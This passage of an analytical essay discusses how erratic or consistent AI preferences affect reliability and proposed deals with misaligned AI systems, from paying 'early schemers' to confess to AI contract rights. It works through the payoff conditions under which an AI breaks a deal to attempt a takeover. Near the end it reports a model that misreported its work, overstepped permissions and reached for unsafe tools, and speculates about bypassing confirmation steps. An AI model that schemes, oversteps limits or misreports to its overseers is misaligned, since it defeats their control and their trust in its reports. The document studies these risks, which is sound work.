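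In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They ran each task many times, usually at least 30. The systematic part (bias) is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and the random part (variance) is the scatter of individual runs around that average. They call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence".

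Suppose two models each have a 50% success rate across ten tasks. The first succeeds half the time at every task, while the second always succeeds at five and always fails at the other five. Measured by squared error, half of the first model's error is random and none of the second's is. The second model would be the better partner, since anyone who knew its record could give it only the five tasks it can do.

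Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. A larger share of a model's error was random when it reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain some of this. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones still had a clearly higher random share, although their accuracy was about the same.

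Greater capability didn't reliably reduce the random share of error. Among the Qwen3 models, that share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size but left the systematic part of the error unchanged.

These results suggest that a partner in a long task will have trouble predicting where the model will fail, even after studying its past failures. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects it. They also note that averaging is often impractical outside a test, because an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file can't undo the action and try again. It would therefore help the partner to put checks before irreversible steps.

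Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, not a measure of unreliability, so it can rise while the total error falls. Under squared error, a model that passes a single test in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 90%, compared with 10% for a model that passes in 10% of runs. The experiments don't settle which row of the table above applies, because runs can differ greatly from each other even if, within each run, one early mistake causes all the rest.

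### Proposals for deals with AI systems

Several writers have proposed making deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and artificial general intelligence with such goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. They argue that a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect.

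An enforceable contract can make cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperating partner has to give that partner d points in damages. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 − d points, while cooperating yields 1. Against a defector, cooperating yields d − 1 points, while defecting yields 0. If d is greater than 1, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If a court catches only half of all breaches, d has to be greater than 2.

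*Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at an earlier stage of AI development. "Early schemers" are systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. According to a summary by one of the post's authors, such systems may have no other good options, so it might make sense to pay them to reveal their misalignment and cooperate.

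The forum page *Dealmaking AI* lists what these deals typically need. The system must not already have a decisive advantage. It must believe that the humans will deliver what they promise and that they could detect a breach. Its goals should take few resources to satisfy, and the compensation has to be large enough. The last two conditions seem to presuppose fairly stable goals, since nobody can set large enough compensation for a system whose goals will have changed by the time the compensation arrives.

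*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, because people's long-term commitments may not be credible. Short deals also leave less time for the system's preferences to change or for its developer to replace it.

### Whether such deals need coherent preferences

There is a good case that inconsistency would defeat these deals. A system with a cycle like Bo's would leave any agreement for an outcome it preferred, which another developer, or a user with the right prompt, could offer. If its choices vary between conversations, some copies will accept a deal and others will refuse it. A copy that accepts can't bind the rest unless they have some reason to go along. It's also unclear whom to pay, because a payment to the company that owns the weights may be worth nothing to the copy that agreed to the deal,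 whose conversation may have ended months before.

Goldstein's own work makes this objection more pressing. If language models are bound to have preference cycles, as he argued in the paper discussed in the last section, the calculation above can't set the damages, because it relies on payoffs. Damages could still work the same way as Bo's deposit.

The harm from erratic choice depends on what the deal requires. Suppose a misaligned model would accept an offer to reveal its misalignment in only 5% of conversations. If the developer makes the offer in 100 independent conversations, the chance that at least one copy accepts is over 99%. The other copies can't take the admission back, so a plot is hard to keep secret if its members are erratic. The developer would have to check the admission, since a harmless model might also make one for the reward or because the prompt suggested it.

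A deal to refrain from something requires every copy of a model to comply every time. If a model has agreed not to sabotage its developer's work, even a 2% failure rate is too high over many decisions. Erratic schemers might therefore be poor partners for a deal that needs years of restraint, though quite good ones for a deal that needs one confession.

A model without coherent preferences could still keep agreements if training gave it a strong enough tendency to do what it had said it would do. Like the resolute chooser from the section on promises, it wouldn't have to prefer the promised outcome each time it came to act. But it is hard to know how far such a tendency extends. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its turns in the Weakest Link but broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, so its behavior in the first game was a poor guide to its behavior in the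 second. A partner therefore needs to test the tendency in circumstances like those of the agreement, including ones in which the model would gain by breaking its word.

Outside enforcement depends less on what goes on inside the system. People can make contracts with corporations, even though a board can have majority cycles and its members change, because a corporation keeps its legal identity and has assets that a court can take. Salib and Goldstein's comparison with corporations is helpful here, but it raises Ruth's problem again. A law that lets an AI system own property has to say whether the owner is the weights, the conversation, the character or something else. A fine won't deter an AI system from breaking a contract if it doesn't care about the owner's money in the conversation where it makes that decision.

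Until someone solves that problem, it seems safer to rely on enforcement that restricts what the system can do. Software can hold a payment until the work passes a test, or block a transfer nobody has approved. These limits work whatever the system's preferences are, as long as it can't get around them, which is harder to ensure as systems become more capable.

### Consistent agents that break agreements

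Such restrictions would still be necessary if a system had perfectly ordered and stable goals, because those goals could favour breaking the agreement. Suppose a system values keeping a deal at 10 points, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It keeps the deal as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below 10%. If it becomes more capable and that chance rises from 5% to 15%, it breaks the deal, even though its preferences haven't changed and its record until then would have looked perfect.

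The same calculation explains why *Dealmaking AI* treats goals that take few resources to satisfy as desirable. If the deal gives the system nearly everything it wants, so that a successful takeover would be worth only 11 points, the system keeps the deal until its chance of success reaches about 91%.

When GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma with other instances of itself, it consistently broke its announcements, at a rate of 90 to 100% in each of the ten rounds. A partner could have predicted its behaviour very well without being able to rely on its announcements.

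When Claude and GPT played the game together, their announcements became accurate, but they cooperated no more than before. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By about the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, so they kept their word only because they had stopped promising anything that would help the others. The agents' ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although they still earned only 2 points each.

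It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an unreliable system is inconsistent or is consistently pursuing something else. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done, proceeded with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

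This behaviour could reflect a stable priority on finishing tasks or erratic judgement about when a task needs permission. Neither article establishes a cause. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI could partly separate the two explanations by restarting the model many times from just before it overstepped, and varying whether it could finish the task without permission. If the model nearly always oversteps when it needs permission to finish, and rarely does otherwise, the cause is more likely to be a stable priority. If it oversteps in a few runs whether or not it needs permission, the cause is more likely to be erratic judgement. A confirmation step before each risky action should catch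 most erratic errors, but a model that consistently puts the task first may try to bypass that step.
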